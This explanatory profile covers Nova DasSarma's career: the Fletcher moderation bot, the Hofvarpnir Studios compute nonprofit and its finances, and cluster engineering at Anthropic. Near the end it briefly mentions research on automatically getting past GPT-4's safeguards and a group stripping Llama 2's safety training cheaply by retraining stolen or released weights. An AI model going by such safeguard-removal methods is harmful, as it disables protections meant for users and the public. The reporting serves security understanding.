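# Nova DasSarma: infrastructure and security work at Anthropic and Hofvarpnir Studios

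## Who is Nova DasSarma, and how did they come to work on AI safety?

Nova DasSarma is a systems engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and a co-founder of Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit that provides computing power to academic researchers. Engineers in this field design, run and protect the machines that other people use to train and study AI models. In 2022 DasSarma described many machine learning experiments as simple ideas that need "pretty ridiculous engineering efforts" to carry out. Anthropic made a similar point in a June 2026 job advertisement, telling applicants that its infrastructure determines how quickly it can train new models and how reliably it can run safety experiments.

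Most of this work involves GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. One GPU is enough for a small experiment. For a large model, engineers connect many computers over a fast network to form a cluster, which they use as one shared resource. Anthropic's 2024 job advertisement *Software Engineer, Systems* describes clusters of thousands to hundreds of thousands of machines. People in the field call the processing power available for training or experiments "compute". Training produces model weights, the numbers a model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the people who build these systems also have to think about theft.

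AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them do what people intend. Capabilities research aims to make them more able in general. Some researchers doubt that the two can be cleanly separated, since a system that ignores its instructions is hardly capable either. DasSarma's stated reason for doing the job still depends on the distinction, because they want to help safety researchers more than they help everyone else.

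Nearly everything public about DasSarma's life before Anthropic comes from one long podcast interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded on 31 March 2022 and published on 14 June. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and grew out of effective altruism, a movement that aims to use reason and evidence to find the most effective ways to help others with time and money. The interview is detailed and often funny about failures, but it is one person's memory, told to a sympathetic host in a conversation that was also a recruitment pitch. Few of its biographical details have a second source.

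### Early training and jobs

DasSarma was doing bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, at the age of 12. The work compared the genomes of different species of haloarchaea, microbes that thrive in very salty places such as the Dead Sea and the Great Salt Lake. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that papers from this period deal with orthologous genes (genes in different species that descend from one ancestral gene) and metagenomics (the study of DNA from a whole community of organisms). Part of the appeal was a possible use in vaccines. Some haloarchaea build gas vesicles, tiny protein structures that provoke little reaction from the human body, and researchers can make these vesicles carry antigens, the molecules by which an immune system recognises a germ.

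DasSarma names one project from those years, HaloWeb, a public database of haloarchaeal genomes studied by the DasSarma laboratory. It now lists 19 organisms, including a square-shaped one and one from an Antarctic lake, with links to genome resources for each and a search across all of them. Its front page lists the laboratory and three papers from 2010 to 2012 but no individual programmer, so the evidence for DasSarma's own contribution comes from the interview.

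DasSarma used hidden Markov models in this work to guess what genes do. Such a model treats a sequence, such as the amino acids in a protein, as the visible output of a chain of hidden states. Each state has a probability of producing each amino acid and a probability of moving to each possible next state. A biologist estimates these probabilities from proteins whose function is already known. For a new protein, the program adds up the probability of every hidden path that could have produced its sequence. If the total is high compared with what chance would give, the new protein probably belongs to the same family and may do a similar job. DasSarma calls this a more primitive form of machine learning, which seems fair because the probabilities come from data, though a person has usually laid out the states beforehand.

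DasSarma's early experience of computer security also came at about age 12. The Macs in the middle-school computer lab had software that blocked NetHack, a text-based adventure game. DasSarma started one of them in a recovery mode that required no password, then changed the password stored in a poorly encrypted file.

DasSarma studied information systems and classics at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Information systems covers computers and the people, data and business processes around them, and much of the course dealt with corporate systems. DasSarma thinks they did their best work there outside the degree, in the university's Division of Information Technology, where they worked on student systems and "kind of fell in love with" the job. According to The Org, a directory of companies and their staff, DasSarma studied for the degree from 2014 to 2018 and started as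 a web application developer at the university in 2014. DasSarma credits UMBC with getting them where they are, but doubts that degrees prepare people well for infrastructure work. The classes they valued most forced them to work on a project with an arbitrary group of people.

They also worked as a systems administrator at the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the US government centre that runs large public databases of genetic and biomedical data. There they tried to move some large systems to a new version of the CentOS operating system. The new version changed a core directory component, and the machines could no longer look up their users properly. DasSarma worked on the fault for several months but never fixed it. They left for other opportunities and say the bug was not the reason. They told the story to explain that many organisations put off security updates because,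 when programs depend on one another, changing one can unintentionally break another.

DasSarma then worked in data engineering at technology companies, including several start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. At each of them, they had to draw a system on paper and then build it from scratch, with a nearly free choice of tools. In their last job before Anthropic, they worked on a no-code system for financial products, which lets people set up software without writing a program. They dealt with banks in that job and came to think that many people there cared about security only as far as compliance rules required.

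The names and dates of these employers are less certain. The Org lists DasSarma as joining I.S. Mavens as a Linux administrator in 2018, then working in 2019 as a data engineer at FlowCommand and at ATHLANE and as a system architect at Promethon Systems. DasSarma names none of these companies in the interview, and The Org's profile leaves out NCBI. The two accounts match on the kind of work and its rough order, but neither shows which company made the financial product or when DasSarma was at NCBI.

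When asked whether they had a career philosophy, DasSarma said that they try "to make choices that bring me more choices". They compared this to how a beginner blacksmith, who owns very little, starts by making a pair of tongs. Their example was a set of small programs for reading fan fiction. One translated a fan fiction site into a protocol that other software could read, another turned that protocol into a single interface for several sources, and another displayed the books in a browser. Each program made the next one easier to build. DasSarma admits to taking on too much this way, and some projects grew too big for them, but they said they regretted none of it.

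### Fletcher

Fletcher, a bot that helps people moderate Discord communities, was the side project that mattered most for DasSarma's later job. DasSarma had already written chatbots for IRC, an older chat system, and had learned to make them personable so that users would be less inclined to abuse them. DasSarma started Fletcher when a friend who ran a Discord server had trouble moderating it, particularly moving things between channels.

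DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that the original model for spotting trouble was "very naive". It scored messages for strong sentiment, mostly negative, and looked for words on a list DasSarma had carefully curated. Experienced moderators already knew what to watch for, so DasSarma wrote down some of their knowledge as explicit rules. Once the rules were running, DasSarma had a record of conversations and whether each one had escalated, and could use it to train classifiers, programs that learn from past examples to sort new cases into categories.

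Fletcher leaves most decisions to people. It models what a conversation looks like when it turns angry or drifts off topic, and alerts a moderator when one seems about to get out of hand. DasSarma reasoned that such systems are too unreliable to act without a human, but can watch every channel, which a human can't. If a moderator responds to an alert and calms everyone down, the training data records a conversation that never got out of hand, and the classifier may learn that the alert was a mistake. DasSarma did not say how they dealt with this, and gave no error rates. They were keeping the current model private because people who know how a filter works can word their messages to avoid it, but they publish each version once they have a better one.

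DasSarma made some deliberately unambitious engineering choices. They wrote Fletcher in Python, which runs more slowly than a language like C but let them make changes quickly. Some of its functions take time that grows with the square of the input size, so ten times the input takes a hundred times as long. DasSarma said beginners often work hard to replace such functions with faster ones. DasSarma prefers to limit the input size and check that the worst case is tolerable.

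DasSarma ran Fletcher's models on a worldwide network of computers. They said almost all of their personal systems were on hardware they owned, much of it in people's basements and on home internet connections that sometimes dropped out. The network was tiny compared with an Anthropic cluster, but running it meant keeping machine learning models working on unreliable machines, for users who might be trying to break them. DasSarma believed that an Anthropic colleague they call Andy valued this as deployment experience.

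### The route into AI safety

DasSarma was around the effective altruism movement for years, but there is limited evidence that it influenced their move into AI safety, and most of that evidence concerns a neighbouring community, the rationalists. As a high-school student, before the autumn of 2014 by The Org's dates, DasSarma read LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well where people were discussing the dangers of advanced AI long before the subject was fashionable. They then "dropped away from it for a while". LessWrong's readers usually call themselves rationalists, and many, though not all, are also effective altruists.

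DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that *Friendship is Optimal*, a story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman about an AI whose abilities grow explosively, was one of the things that made them think safety might matter for such systems. They did not say when they read it. The nonprofit is named after the company that builds the AI in the story.

The strongest sign of a tie to effective altruism itself is an entry on The Org, which lists DasSarma as treasurer of the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub (REACH) in 2019. REACH's founder recalled in *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* that the idea began around December 2017 as a wish to buy a decommissioned church, and grew out of concern that many people in the community were lonely, depressed or anxious. Effective altruist money helped support the hub. Its manager, Spikes, listed grants of $5,000 from the EA Meta Fund in November 2018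 and $14,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism that December, after $24,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

If the entry is right, DasSarma held a position of some trust in an organisation that effective altruists funded and used, well before the interview. The entry is much weaker evidence of an interest in AI. *Effective Altruist Group Debugging at REACH* (hamnox, 2019) advertised a gathering at the hub in early September where people would pair up to talk through problems, from organising a schedule to working out what they cared about after quitting a job. Someone could keep the accounts of a place like that out of friendship or because they liked the people there. DasSarma did not mention REACH in the interview, and said only that they "ended up back in the Bay", the area around San Francisco, and that people there were talking about AI safety.

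DasSarma got the job through a friend at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. The friend was talking with Andy about research when Andy mentioned that Anthropic needed help with infrastructure, and the friend replied, "you should talk to Nova". DasSarma had been an engineer for years by then. There is no record of whether the friend was involved in effective altruism.

DasSarma's reasons for wanting the job do show the movement's way of thinking, though they did not credit it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether they had cared about AI safety beforehand or had come mainly for the engineering. DasSarma began with the engineering, mentioning the hidden Markov models, the chatbots and Fletcher. On safety, they said that a shortage of infrastructure seemed to be holding the research back, that they could give safety researchers an advantage by supplying it, and that they thought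 such work would have the highest impact at Anthropic. This reasoning is very close to 80,000 Hours' advice to find a scarce skill and use it where it makes the most difference. DasSarma may have absorbed the idea in Berkeley, or reached it alone after years of watching projects stall because no one could run the machines. They also clearly enjoyed the work for its own sake. When Wiblin asked what they liked about the job, they first named "all the computers I can eat".

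## What is Hofvarpnir Studios, and what did it set out to do?

DasSarma and Shauna Kravec founded Hofvarpnir Studios in 2021 to give academic AI safety researchers more compute. The studio bought its own cluster, and its founders also planned to link that cluster to GPUs that university labs already had. DasSarma thought academic computing had fallen behind industry's, which mattered because some behaviours of language models appear only in large ones.

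The project began with an Nvidia 3090 graphics card that Kravec had bought for her home computer, mostly, DasSarma thinks, to play Half-Life: Alyx. Some friends of theirs were safety researchers who couldn't get enough compute at their labs, so they set up a remote connection that let the friends run experiments on Kravec's desktop. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that this single card helped the research enough to be worth the trouble, which they found ridiculous. They thought an organisation should be doing this, and knew of none that was.

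The founders named Hofvarpnir Studios after the AI company in *Friendship is Optimal*, though the name originally comes from a horse in Norse mythology. DasSarma calls the choice tongue-in-cheek, joking that if someone reads the story and decides to build an AI like the one in it, at least the company's name is already taken.

### The grants

DasSarma credits the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund with getting the first machines online. Its grant was probably $50,000. Hofvarpnir received exactly that much in contributions in 2021, according to Siviq, a website that republishes US nonprofits' tax returns, but the public data omits donors' names.

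Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, then recommended a much larger grant of $1,443,540 over three years for a cluster to serve the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at the same university, would also use the cluster. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios* dates the award to March 2022, the same month DasSarma gave the interview.

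DasSarma put the price of an A100, a GPU that Nvidia makes for data centres, at about $24,000. At that price, the first grant would buy two cards and the second 60, with nothing left for servers, networking, hosting or staff. Hofvarpnir spent $1,185,481 on server hardware and components in 2022, about 82% of Open Philanthropy's grant and enough for 49 A100s. The cluster probably had fewer, since the money also paid for other hardware, but the tax return doesn't list the GPU models.

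### The first machines

The founders began by buying components to assemble themselves. DasSarma had built their own network cheaply this way and still recommends it to anyone starting a scrappy project, but called it "a pretty big mistake" for Hofvarpnir. The founders had technical problems and trouble fitting the parts together. A rack, the metal frame that holds servers, was a centimetre narrower than advertised, and one machine didn't fit until they removed its faceplate. The delays mattered more than the savings, especially as both founders had full-time jobs.

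For later expansions they turned to a systems integrator, a company that assembles complete servers from parts it knows will work together. A customer can then order more of the same unit. A network switch can carry only so much traffic, though, so a buyer who expects to add machines may need to pay for a bigger one at the start. DasSarma also advised looking for cheap power and space, because rent for many servers is a big cost.

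### How the pooling works

DasSarma described Hofvarpnir as "essentially federated clusters", meaning separate groups of machines in different places, with one system assigning work across all of them. Some of the machines have more powerful GPUs, while others have more memory, faster storage or better general-purpose processors. Anthropic's machines were all the same, which DasSarma said made assigning work easier in some ways.

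To run an experiment on this system, a researcher first puts the program in a container, a package that also holds the software the program depends on. Without a container, a program that works in one lab may fail in another that has a different version of some library. A scheduler, the software that decides when and where each job runs, then starts the container on a free machine that meets the job's needs. In early 2022, most of DasSarma's work for Hofvarpnir was writing software to help academics put their programs in containers. DasSarma was also writing parts of the scheduler and hoped to make them public.

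Many labs own GPUs that sit idle between experiments, and the scheduler lets other labs borrow them. If Steinhardt wanted to use more computers than he had, and CHAI wasn't using some of its own, the scheduler could send the extra work to CHAI's machines. The lending lab has to accept other people's code on its computers. Containers can offer some protection against that code, but DasSarma said most don't.

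Pooling GPUs can save researchers time. Suppose ten researchers each own one GPU and use it 20% of the time. One of them wants to run an experiment eight times with different settings, and each run takes six hours. On a single GPU, running them one after another takes 48 hours. In a pool, the researcher can start all eight at once if at least seven of the other nine GPUs are free, and finish in six hours.

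Each of those nine is free with probability 0.8. If the owners' habits are independent, the probability that exactly *k* of them are free is

C(9, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* GPUs from nine. For seven, eight and nine free GPUs this gives 0.302, 0.302 and 0.134, which add up to about 0.74. So about 74% of the time the researcher can start every run immediately and have all the results in six hours, provided no owner takes a GPU back halfway through.

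The 20% usage figure comes from an example DasSarma gave, but they also suggested 40% for people sharing a cluster (a number they said they were making up) and 50% for labs. The chance of finding seven free GPUs falls to 23% at 40% usage and to 9% at 50%.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Researchers in the same field submit papers to the same conferences, so they tend to need their GPUs in the same weeks. DasSarma said that just before a deadline the compute was often all gone, including the large GPU servers that Amazon rents out. If each of the other nine GPUs is busy 80% of the time in such a week, the chance that at least seven are free is about 1 in 3,200. The pool would still help somewhat, because on average about two of the nine would be free, and with three GPUs the researcher could finish in 18 hours if the owners didn't take theirs back. But sharing helps least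 in the weeks DasSarma was worried about. Buying more machines helps more, although labs with the same deadline will compete for those as well.

Pooling is also poorly suited to one very large job. When many GPUs train a single model together, they have to exchange results constantly, and DasSarma pointed out that splitting machines between sites limits how big such a job can be. One copy of a model with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 16 gigabits. Sending it takes 16 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second, and a hundredth of a second over the 1,600-gigabit links in some purpose-built clusters. A training run may need many thousands of exchanges of about that size. The eight separate runs in the example avoid the problem because they don't need to exchange anything until they finish.

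It is unclear how many idle GPUs were ever borrowed from other labs. The tax returns describe the cluster that Hofvarpnir bought and the researchers who used it, but don't mention any borrowed GPUs.

### Who could use it

Hofvarpnir chose to serve only people who worked entirely on AI safety research, and it looked for a record of published safety work. DasSarma said that, besides Steinhardt and CHAI, it was working with researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and at Mila, and hoped to talk to some at Princeton. DasSarma thought work on large language models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, was held back most by a lack of compute.

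DasSarma said the rule was strict because Hofvarpnir wasn't equipped to judge borderline cases. They didn't claim to be an expert on safety, and planned to ask Kravec, Steinhardt, CHAI and other researchers already on the cluster who else should have access. The rule also partly addressed the worry that extra compute would speed up AI in general, though DasSarma accepted that this could still happen.

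DasSarma called compute "kind of a carrot" for steering research and agreed with Wiblin that access might tempt people who were undecided about what to work on. But Hofvarpnir's rule was to admit only committed safety researchers, so it could do little to attract undecided ones. DasSarma left borderline cases for later, "if things go well". Hofvarpnir's mission statement also promised a smaller cluster for independent safety researchers, which could help people without a university lab.

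The founders also wanted to train engineers. Beginners struggle to get experience with large systems because few people will hand an expensive cluster to someone who has never run one. DasSarma hoped to hire junior people with a little experience running software systems, let them learn on Hofvarpnir's odd mix of machines, and keep them in AI safety afterwards. At the time of the interview, they were trying to fill one full-time support job. They admitted that "running one and a half jobs all the time" could be stressful for the founders.

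Hofvarpnir doesn't seem to have made that hire, at least not as a member of staff. Its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 list no employees and no pay for the officers. It paid $45,774 in fees for unspecified services over 2022 and 2023, which might have covered a contractor.

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, offers a similar service on a larger scale, with free access and a dedicated support team. Its cluster has 256 A100s, more than five times as many as Hofvarpnir's whole hardware budget could have bought. At DasSarma's price, they would cost about $6.1 million. According to the center's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and the machines exchange data at 1,600 gigabits per second, so the cluster suits large single jobs that a scattered pool of GPUs handles badly.

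The centre also limits access to that cluster, accepting new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It publishes a long list of the research it has supported, including an automatic method for getting past GPT-4's safeguards and a simple lie detector for language models. In its returns, Hofvarpnir mentions researchers publishing "works that advance the field of AI safety" but doesn't name any.

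### What happened to it

Siviq has Hofvarpnir's returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the table, "hosting" means renting space, power and a network connection in someone else's data centre.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,443,540 | $5,000 | $66,500 |
| Income from compute hours and support | $0 | $54,716 | $0 |
| Hosting | $39,160 | $135,397 | $70,142 |
| Rented cloud computing | $31,885 | $57,897 | $0 |
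| Cash at the end of the year | $185,429 | $10,924 | $3,216 |
| DasSarma's reported hours per week | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Open Philanthropy's grant was meant to cover three years, but Hofvarpnir recorded an amount equal to the full grant in 2022 and immediately spent most of it on hardware, leaving roughly $258,000 for everything else. Nearly all the cash was gone by the end of 2023. Someone, possibly the partner labs, paid for computing time that year, and new donations covered most of the bills in 2024. The $3,216 left at the end of 2024 would have paid for about 17 days of hosting at that year's rate.

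The returns also show losses of about $400,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, which look worse than they were. Most of the 2024 loss was depreciation, an accounting charge for aging equipment. Hofvarpnir's cash fell by only $7,708 that year, and it still owned all the hardware it had bought.

It is harder to tell how much researchers used the machines. According to the 2022 return, the new cluster served Steinhardt's lab, CHAI and "dozens of independent researchers" that year. But Hofvarpnir didn't start depreciating the hardware until 2023, when its hosting bill more than tripled, so much of the cluster may have come into use only then. Cause IQ's *Hofvarpnir Studios* lists the 2022 return as reaching the tax authority on 19 October 2023, so whoever wrote it could have counted researchers who first used the cluster in 2023.

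The 2024 return names only Steinhardt's lab, again alongside dozens of independent researchers. CHAI may have stopped using the cluster, though the return lists Steinhardt's lab only as an example. Much of the wording is the same as in the previous year's return, including a misspelling of Berkeley, and it still dates the hardware purchase to "the prior year", which was no longer true. The mention of dozens of researchers may also be left over from the earlier text.

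Other figures suggest that Hofvarpnir had become less active by then. The hosting bill fell by almost half in 2024, though a cheaper contract could explain that. DasSarma and Kravec also cut their reported time from five hours a week each to half an hour, which is enough to pay bills and restart a server but probably not to develop a scheduler or train a junior engineer.

Hofvarpnir reported that it was still operating in 2024. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant ran out around March 2025, and there is little public information about what has happened to the cluster since.

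## What systems work has DasSarma done at Anthropic?

While Hofvarpnir was spending its grants on a few dozen GPUs, DasSarma was working on much larger clusters at Anthropic. The Org says they started that job in October 2021, and they had joined by that December, when their name appeared on an Anthropic paper. In March 2022 they were lead systems architect, responsible for the company's computers and their security, and were also leading the hiring of infrastructure engineers. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that a systems architect does roughly what an architect does for a building, "but without an architecture degree. So we make more mistakes." Anthropic had too few people for the work and too many tasks that all seemed to be the top priority. DasSarma thought it could take on another four or five people like them without slowing down.

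DasSarma's later titles vary. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, quotes them as technical lead for Anthropic infrastructure in *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes*, about a product it announced in July 2025. At AWS's re:Invent conference later that year, one host introduced them as head of infrastructure and another as infrastructure lead. Eric Boyd is now head of infrastructure; Bloomberg's *Anthropic Poaches Microsoft Executive to Lead Infrastructure* (2026) reported in April that he was joining. Google Cloud's *Nova DasSarma*, an undated speaker profile probably from 2026, gives "Systems Lead", and DasSarma describes themselves as systems team lead.

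The AWS host may have been using "head of infrastructure" loosely, so Boyd's arrival doesn't show that DasSarma's job got smaller. In a job advertisement, Anthropic describes the systems team as keeping its computing power available and helping it recover from faults. One part of the team looks after custom schedulers and the software that controls the clusters.

### Choosing the size of a cluster

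An AI company has to commit to a cluster size before it knows exactly which experiments it will run. In 2022 DasSarma said this was probably Anthropic's biggest design problem, because the choice "determines really big price numbers". If the cluster is too small, the largest experiment won't fit, and if it is too big, expensive machines sit idle. The size also affects the design, since software or network layouts that work at one scale can fail at a larger one.

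DasSarma compared the problem to renting an office. Anthropic had rented two floors and not filled them both, so it was paying for empty space. Two small offices in different places would have been easier to fill, but each team would have had to fit in one of them. Splitting GPUs between sites involves the same tradeoff.

The other main choice is how much to spend on the network. Suppose the GPUs in a cluster repeatedly calculate for one second and then exchange results for half a second. They are calculating two-thirds of the time. A faster network that cuts the exchange to a tenth of a second would raise that to 91%, and the cluster would get through 36% more work. The faster network is worth buying if it adds less than 36% to the cost of the cluster. In practice, engineers also try to have the GPUs exchange results while they calculate, which makes a slow network less of a problem and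 complicates the decision.

### Keeping the chips busy

DasSarma described the aim as minimising slack and keeping the most expensive part of the system working. In an AI cluster, that part is the GPUs, which often have to wait for data. Even inside a single GPU, the arithmetic circuits can work much faster than the memory can supply them with numbers.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Engineers use it to tell whether memory will limit the program's speed. According to Nvidia's data sheet, an A100 can do about 312 trillion operations a second and move about 2 trillion bytes a second, so a program needs to do roughly 156 operations per byte to keep the chip fully busy.

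Multiplying two large matrices, or grids of numbers, can pass that threshold easily. If each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns, the multiplication takes about 2*n*³ operations. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6*n*² bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore

2*n*³ / 6*n*² = *n*/3,

which reaches 156 when *n* is 468. Large language models use matrices with thousands of rows.

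Answering one user at a time is much less efficient. For each word or piece of a word, the GPU reads every weight from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is two operations for two bytes, an arithmetic intensity of 1, so the chip does less than 1% of the arithmetic it could. If it answers 156 users at once, it can read each weight once and use it 156 times, which raises the intensity to about 156, ignoring the other data it has to move. This is one reason AI companies process many requests together.

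In the interview, DasSarma used "arithmetic intensity" more loosely, to mean how close a processor gets to its theoretical speed, which engineers usually call utilisation. A program can have high arithmetic intensity and still get poor utilisation, for example because its GPU is waiting for another machine to finish.

### Coping with failures

Machine failures are routine in a large cluster. If each machine fails once every five years on average, a job running on 10,000 machines will lose one about every four and a half hours. When all of them are training one model, a single failure can stop the whole job, which then loses any work done since it last saved its progress.

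In 2022 DasSarma said this was one of the reasons Anthropic used Kubernetes, open-source software that runs containers across many machines. Users specify what should be running, and Kubernetes keeps comparing that with what is actually running. If a machine fails, Kubernetes can restart its containers on a healthy one.

DasSarma gave a more detailed account at re:Invent in 2025. The figures here come from an automatic transcript of the talk that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, so a few may be slightly off. By the time of the talk, EKS, Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, ran more than 99% of Anthropic's computing on AWS. The containers had grown to about 35 gigabytes each, and the time it took to copy one onto a replacement machine sometimes determined how long a training job was down.

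Anthropic and AWS found that the delay came from unpacking the container, which was keeping a single processor core busy. Spreading the work over several cores cut the typical time by almost five minutes. In the example above, saving five minutes after each failure would recover about 2% of the cluster's time, equivalent to adding about 200 machines to a cluster of 10,000.

### Scheduling whole jobs

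Anthropic also wrote its own scheduler, Cartographer, for its largest jobs. The standard Kubernetes scheduler places containers one small group at a time, which suits a website, where each new copy is useful as soon as it starts. A training job may need thousands of these groups and can't begin until they are all in place.

Scheduling each part of a job separately can also leave two jobs stuck. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 free machines and two jobs need 600 each. If the scheduler gives 500 to each job, neither can start, and each holds machines the other needs. Cartographer uses a view of the whole cluster to assign all of a job's machines at once. It also places parts of a job that communicate a lot close together on the network. In Kazuya's transcript, DasSarma says that good placement can make a job two to three times as fast, or determine whether it can run at all.

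DasSarma was writing scheduling software for Hofvarpnir in 2022, so they knew this kind of problem well, but it's unclear from the talk who wrote Cartographer. Anthropic was considering releasing the code. The Kubernetes developers were working on something similar, and DasSarma wasn't sure whether Anthropic would switch to it.

### One very large cluster

DasSarma argued for running one giant Kubernetes cluster instead of several modest ones, which engineers often prefer because a fault in one cluster doesn't affect the others. DasSarma would start a new cluster only to remove a single point of failure that they couldn't remove any other way. If a program is too big for one cluster, someone has to write software to coordinate several, which amounts to building a second Kubernetes on top of the first. A single pool also makes it easier to find work for idle machines, and DasSarma treated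 idle time as a number their team had to reduce.

Ordinary Kubernetes couldn't manage a cluster as big as Anthropic wanted. It records every machine and container in a database, and several copies of that database have to agree on each change. AWS engineers moved the agreement step into a separate system, kept the records in memory instead of on disk, and split the busiest ones into separate databases. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025) puts the new limit at 800,000 Nvidia GPUs, or 1.6 million of Amazon's own Trainium chips. AWS counts Anthropic's clusters among the largest it hosts but doesn't give their size.

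For Anthropic, the share of changes that Kubernetes recorded within 15 milliseconds rose from 35% to 90%. This measures how quickly the controlling software responds, and is a poor guide to how fast a model trains. AWS did the redesign. DasSarma's team pushed for bigger clusters, and had been running its jobs on the new system for about six months by the time of the talk.

Large clusters caused new problems too. Anthropic had been running hundreds of copies of the program that looks up other machines' addresses. Each copy stored only its own recent answers, so it often had to forward requests to another server. Fewer, larger copies worked better. DasSarma also complained that Kubernetes runs about 30 of its control programs as a single process, so a problem in one puts the others at risk.

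Anthropic has since worked with Google on an even larger system. *What's new in GKE at Next '26* (Bradstock and Singh, 2026) announced updates to GKE, Google's managed version of Kubernetes, at the company's cloud conference in April 2026. A session there, Google Cloud's *GKE hypercluster*, presented a design by Google and Anthropic that manages more than a million AI chips in different regions as one pool. Another, Google Cloud's *How Anthropic uses GKE and TPUs to scale resilient AI*, covered ways to remove faulty hardware without deleting and rebuilding the group of chips around it. DasSarma's team works on these problems, but the session descriptions don't name any engineers, so DasSarma's own role in the designs is unknown.

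### The research papers

DasSarma is a co-author of several well-known Anthropic papers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) reports tests of simple ways to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022) describes training models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), published later that year, describes having a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a written list of principles.

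Anthropic's papers from this period have long author lists that include the engineers who ran the computers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) distinguishes research from infrastructure work and credits DasSarma as a core infrastructure contributor. Induction heads are small mechanisms inside a language model that detect when a pattern from earlier in the text is repeating and predict that it will continue as before. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that many of Anthropic's researchers understood machine learning systems more deeply than they did, and that "at the end of the day, I'm not driving the research forward".

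### Does this work speed up dangerous AI?

A more efficient cluster makes every experiment on it cheaper, including the ones that make AI more capable. If the world needs more time to learn how to control advanced AI, someone who is very good at building clusters could be making things worse. People raised this objection online when Rob Wiblin said he was going to interview DasSarma. DasSarma said "I think there's a chance" when asked how worried they were that their work would improve capabilities more than they wanted.

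DasSarma's first defence of the work was that it is "at worst a harm reduction measure". Some people believe that no one will ever make large language models safe. DasSarma had some sympathy with this view but said they would do the same job even if it were true, because the work gave people working on other kinds of AI more time.

This is hard to follow, because better clusters bring powerful language models sooner, which leaves less time for the alternatives. DasSarma's work could still leave more time if Anthropic's influence made other companies more careful, or if its safety research kept imperfect models under control for longer. DasSarma didn't say which of these they had in mind.

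They also argued that if the US shut the research down, the safety researchers would stop and only people determined to build more capable AI would carry on. That is a reasonable worry about a ban in one country, but it doesn't help an individual engineer decide whether to take the job, since people can turn down work at Anthropic without any ban. The argument also seems weaker now that the largest training jobs need enormous clusters, which few companies can build and are hard to hide.

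DasSarma's third argument was that if everyone who cared about safety refused to work at a lab that also did capabilities research, only the people who wanted to "crank it to 11" would be left there. DasSarma thought even a typical engineer doing non-safety work at OpenAI or DeepMind was probably reducing the risk of catastrophe, because it was better for the most capable AI to be in a few organisations that took safety seriously and could cooperate. They gave induction heads as an example of a discovery that came from trying to understand models rather than make them more powerful.

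Critics of Anthropic have since argued that its founders were speeding up AI before the company existed. Several founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and GPT-3 encouraged other companies to build large models. The critics say Anthropic then added another competitor, and moved from cautious internal research to selling models to businesses and the military. They also point out that training models on human preferences, usually described as safety research, made the models much easier to sell. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, one of DasSarma's papers, gives this some support. It reports that its safety training improved larger models' scores on almost all the standard language tests used.

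DasSarma's 2025 talk also supports part of the criticism. In 2022 they mostly discussed experiments, but in the 2025 talk they promoted Anthropic's newest model as the best in the world at writing code and described a company that wanted to keep scaling up indefinitely. Much of the computing power was used to run finished models for users.

All this work shares the same machines, so a better scheduler helps every team that uses the cluster, even though DasSarma took the job to give safety researchers an advantage over everyone else. Suppose Anthropic and a rival each have 100 units of compute, and Anthropic uses 10 for safety research while the rival uses 5. If DasSarma's team makes Anthropic's cluster 20% more efficient, safety research across the two companies rises from 15 units to 17, and everything else rises from 185 to 203. Safety's share goes up from 7.5% to 7.7%. Someone who thinks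 safety research mainly needs to keep pace with capabilities could call that progress, but someone more worried about moving too fast would object to the 18 extra units of other work and wish DasSarma hadn't taken the job.

DasSarma's argument that safety-minded people should stay at these labs is most convincing for those who can change what a lab does, such as a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw or a manager who can delay a release. It is less convincing for someone who mainly makes the whole company faster. DasSarma's security work is a better reason to stay, because keeping a dangerous model from being stolen helps with safety without making the next one easier to train.

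## What did DasSarma do and recommend to keep AI models from being stolen?

DasSarma thought AI models were an obvious target for thieves because they cost so much to make and take up so little space. In 2022 a company could spend millions of dollars training a language model and end up with weights that filled a couple of gigabytes, about the size of a downloaded film.

A stolen AI model needs only enough GPUs to run it, while other stolen technology is often harder to use. Hackers had taken data from the chip maker Nvidia that February, and DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that the data probably wouldn't help a rival much. Making a chip also takes factories and very skilled engineers, and Nvidia would have moved on by the time anyone finished a copy.

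They also worried about what other people might do with a powerful model. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, later ran a research group that tested this on Meta's Llama 2. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he reports that the group removed the model's safety training for a few hundred dollars.

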